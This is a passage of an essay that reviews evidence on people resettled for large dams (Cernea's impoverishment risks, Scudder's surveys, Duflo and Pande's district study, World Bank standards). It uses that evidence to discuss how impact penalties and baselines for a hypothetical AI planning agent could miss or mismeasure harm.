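| Food insecurity | Long after the move for Sri Lanka's Victoria dam, 55% of resettled families still received food stamps |
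| Loss of common property | In dry regions of India, shared land supplies 91–100% of poor households' firewood |
| Social disintegration | After the move for India's Rengali dam, families postponed weddings and villages gave up their harvest feasts |

The last risk is also economic, because poor households lend each other money, share food and look after each other's children. In the Philippines, such help raised the income of the poorest fifth of households by more than 75%. If officials scatter a village across several sites, each family may receive a house and a field but lose the neighbours it relied on.

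Cernea hoped that planners would use the list to prevent the losses it predicts. A designer could turn most of the list into auxiliary goals by checking whether each household could still farm, earn wages, find firewood and stay healthy. The last item on the list is harder to include because it depends on where the other households end up.

The timing of a survey also matters. Displaced people often get construction jobs that disappear after a few years, so a survey taken while a dam is being built could show a healthy local economy.

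Cernea chose his examples to illustrate the risks, so they don't show how often each one occurs. The World Commission on Dams gave broader figures, reporting that at least 46% of the 10 million Chinese people resettled for reservoirs were in extreme poverty, and that 72% of the 32,000 people displaced by Indonesia's Kedung Ombo dam were worse off. The anthropologist Thayer Scudder, one of the commissioners, later surveyed 50 large dams and found enough evidence to judge living standards at 44 of them. At 36 of the 44, most resettled people ended up worse off.

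Most of these studies compare people with their own past or with a poverty line, and few compare them with a similar community that stayed where it was. Some of the families might have become poorer without the move. The comparison can also hide harm, because the damage often starts long before anyone moves. Once officials mark a valley for flooding, governments stop building schools there and farmers stop improving their land, sometimes for decades. If surveyors record incomes just before construction, the baseline is already depressed. A developer could then "restore" the villagers' incomes and leave them much poorer than if nobody had proposed the dam. An inaction baseline that started on the agent's first day on site would also omit this earlier harm.

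### Why cash often fails to replace what people lost

Governments have most often compensated people with a single payment. Several years after families near an Indonesian reservoir received cash, a survey found that they owned 47% less land and that their income had halved.

For example, suppose officials value a family's two hectares at $5,000 each and pay the family $10,000. Hundreds of other families are also looking for land, so the price rises to $8,000 a hectare, and the family can afford only 1.25 hectares. It also gets nothing for the common pasture where its goats grazed. An agent that treated the $10,000 as equal to the two hectares would record no loss.

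Payments can also go to the wrong person. Among the Gwembe Tonga people of what is now Zambia, women traditionally held rights to land. The colonial authorities who built the Kariba dam recognised only men as owners, so women lost their land without compensation.

Still, people don't always want everything replaced in kind. At Turkey's Aslantas dam, only 75 of roughly 1,000 displaced families asked for resettlement, and the rest chose cash. The World Bank reviewers criticised a project for giving people new houses when they would have preferred money. At Pakistan's Tarbela dam, some 20,000 people never received the land they were due, because one province provided less than it had promised. A family that doubts such promises may sensibly take the cash, even if it is too little.

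### Gains in one district and losses in another

Decision-makers often defend displacement by arguing that a project's total benefits exceed its total costs. Cernea objects that benefits to other people don't compensate those who are displaced.

The best-known test of who gains is a 2007 study of Indian irrigation dams by the economists Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande. Governments may build dams where farming is already doing well, so simply comparing districts with and without dams could mislead. Duflo and Pande used the slopes of each district's rivers and the wider trend in dam construction to predict how many dams it would get, then studied how harvests and poverty changed with the predicted number. Moderate slopes suit irrigation dams, so districts with such rivers, rich or poor, tend to get more dams when construction picks up. The method works if river slopes affect changes in harvests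 and poverty only through dams, after accounting for other differences between districts.

In districts downstream of a dam, farm output rose, harvests depended less on rainfall and rural poverty fell. In the district where the dam stood, output didn't rise significantly, harvests became more variable and poverty increased. Evidently nobody had passed enough of the gains upstream to make up for the losses. The study measured whole districts, so displaced families could have lost much more than the district figures show.

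An agent that relies on averages could repeat this pattern. Suppose a water project raises the attainable utility of 1,000 town households from 10 to 11 and lowers that of 100 village households from 10 to 1. The average rises from 10 to 10.09, although the villagers lose 90% of their attainable utility, like the bystander trapped in the hallway in Yang and colleagues' experiment. AUP counts gains and losses alike as change, so they wouldn't cancel, but more than half of the average change of 1.73 would come from the town's gain.

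Counting only losses gives a penalty of 0.82. The penalty would be the same if all 1,100 households had each lost 0.82 points, which is a much milder outcome. Setting a minimum level for every household would distinguish the two cases if the agent had a reliable estimate for each household.

Sometimes a project's total losses exceed its total benefits. In northern Nigeria, farming, fishing and woodland on a floodplain yielded about $32 for every 1,000 cubic metres of water. An irrigation scheme supplied by dams upstream yielded $1.73 for the same amount of water, or 4 cents after operating costs. The World Commission on Dams cites an analysis which found that completing all the planned dams and irrigation schemes would cause a net loss of about $20 million, which a planner who counted only irrigated crops would have missed.

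### The cost of not building

Refusing a project can also leave people poor. In São Paulo, Brazil, about 100,000 homes in informal settlements had electricity by 1983. People's health improved once they stopped breathing smoke from candles and kerosene lamps, and their electricity bills gave them an official address, which helped them get credit. Dams also contributed to India's food supply, but estimates of the contribution vary. The commission's Indian study attributed 10% of the growth in food production since 1950 to newly irrigated land, while a government agency put the share at 30%. The downstream districts that Duflo and Pande studied would have stayed poorer without the dams.

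People who would have benefited from a rejected project are harder to identify than displaced villagers, and no resettlement survey includes them. An agent that refused every plan that would displace anyone would ignore them. Cernea himself considers irrigation, power and roads indisputably necessary, but argues that the people displaced for them need not be impoverished.

For most of his career, Scudder thought a well-managed dam could do more good than harm. According to International Rivers' *Large Dams Just Aren't Worth the Cost*, he concluded at 84 that large dams aren't worth building. His change of mind matters because he had studied displaced people since 1956 and had often advised on dam projects. A council that rejects a large dam can still seek water and electricity by other means. In the invented valley, it could choose Dam B or repair the leaks.

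A long delay may be the worst outcome for the valley, because farmers won't invest while the threat of flooding remains. If an agent can't decide, it should at least tell people which areas it has ruled out.

### Where resettlement went better

After a long campaign, local people at Brazil's Itá dam reached an agreement with the power company that let them manage their own resettlement. Some still waited years for compensation or services. In Uganda, planners of the Mubuku III hydropower project met local leaders early enough to reroute canals, so fewer people had to move. World Bank evaluators found that resettlement succeeded even in the remote Yantan area of China and credited a clear mandate to restore people's incomes.

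The World Bank's *Early experience with involuntary resettlement* lists a strong agency, good laws, community involvement and adequate funding among the factors that explain results. The 2014 reviewers thought the most important predictor of success was the borrower's capacity to manage resettlement. An AI planner can't supply most of these. It might hand an excellent programme to an office with too few staff and no budget, so its forecast should include who will carry out the plan and how they have performed before.

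The more people a project displaces, the harder it is to resettle them well. China's government tried hard to help the people displaced by the Danjiangkou reservoir, but in 1996 about 35,000 of those resettled around one city were still below the official poverty line. This is a strong reason to prefer a design that displaces fewer people over one that displaces more and promises to look after them.

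### Rules, consent and the order of work

The World Bank's current standard on resettlement has applied to new projects since 2018. Borrowers must avoid displacement where they can, pay the full cost of replacing lost assets, and restore or improve livelihoods. The standard covers people who lose income but not their homes, and gives some protection to people without legal title. As written, it addresses most of the errors described above.

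Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from projects that began under earlier rules, so it can't show whether the new standard works better. River Resource Hub's *What’s Wrong with the World Bank’s Approach to Resettlement?* credits the Bank's guidelines with reducing the number of people who had to move and leaving most of those who did move less poor than they would otherwise have been. In most cases, though, their living standards didn't recover. IIED's *Resettlement from large dams* notes that lenders have kept improving their policies, but that no studies in research journals confirm better results. A senior Bank official, quoted by ICIJ, said the Bank was still "far behind where we should be" in helping displaced communities.

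A stronger principle, called free, prior and informed consent, applies to indigenous peoples. It means that a community should be able to decide on a project without pressure, before work begins and with the relevant facts. The World Bank requires this consent in some circumstances, such as before a project relocates indigenous people from land they have traditionally used, but it doesn't require everyone in the community to agree.

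Requiring an agent to obtain consent would leave the decision to the people who bear the harm, which no impact penalty does. But consent can still fail. If 241 families are forecast to be moved and the actual number is 1,700, nobody has given informed consent. A community's representatives may not represent its women or its tenants. A government can also break its agreements. After the Bayano dam displaced the Kuna and Emberá peoples, Panama's government failed to honour both its original agreements and later ones.

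A planner could reduce that last risk by controlling the order of work. Authorities filled the reservoir of India's Bargi dam without warning and submerged 162 villages. At Yacyretá, developers took 20 years to resettle just over 30% of the displaced people and had less than two years to move the rest before the reservoir was due to fill. An agent could follow a fixed rule that a dam's gates stay open until every household has its new land and an independent inspector has confirmed it. One family could then delay a town's water supply, so the rule would need a way to settle disputes.

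People downstream would still be exposed, because their losses begin only after the dam starts holding back water. Some dam operators release artificial floods to keep floodplain farms and fisheries alive. One study valued a flood release from a planned dam on Kenya's Tana River at $50 million or more for the people downstream. The dam's owners have to give up some of their water for these floods, so it is safest to agree on how much before they build.
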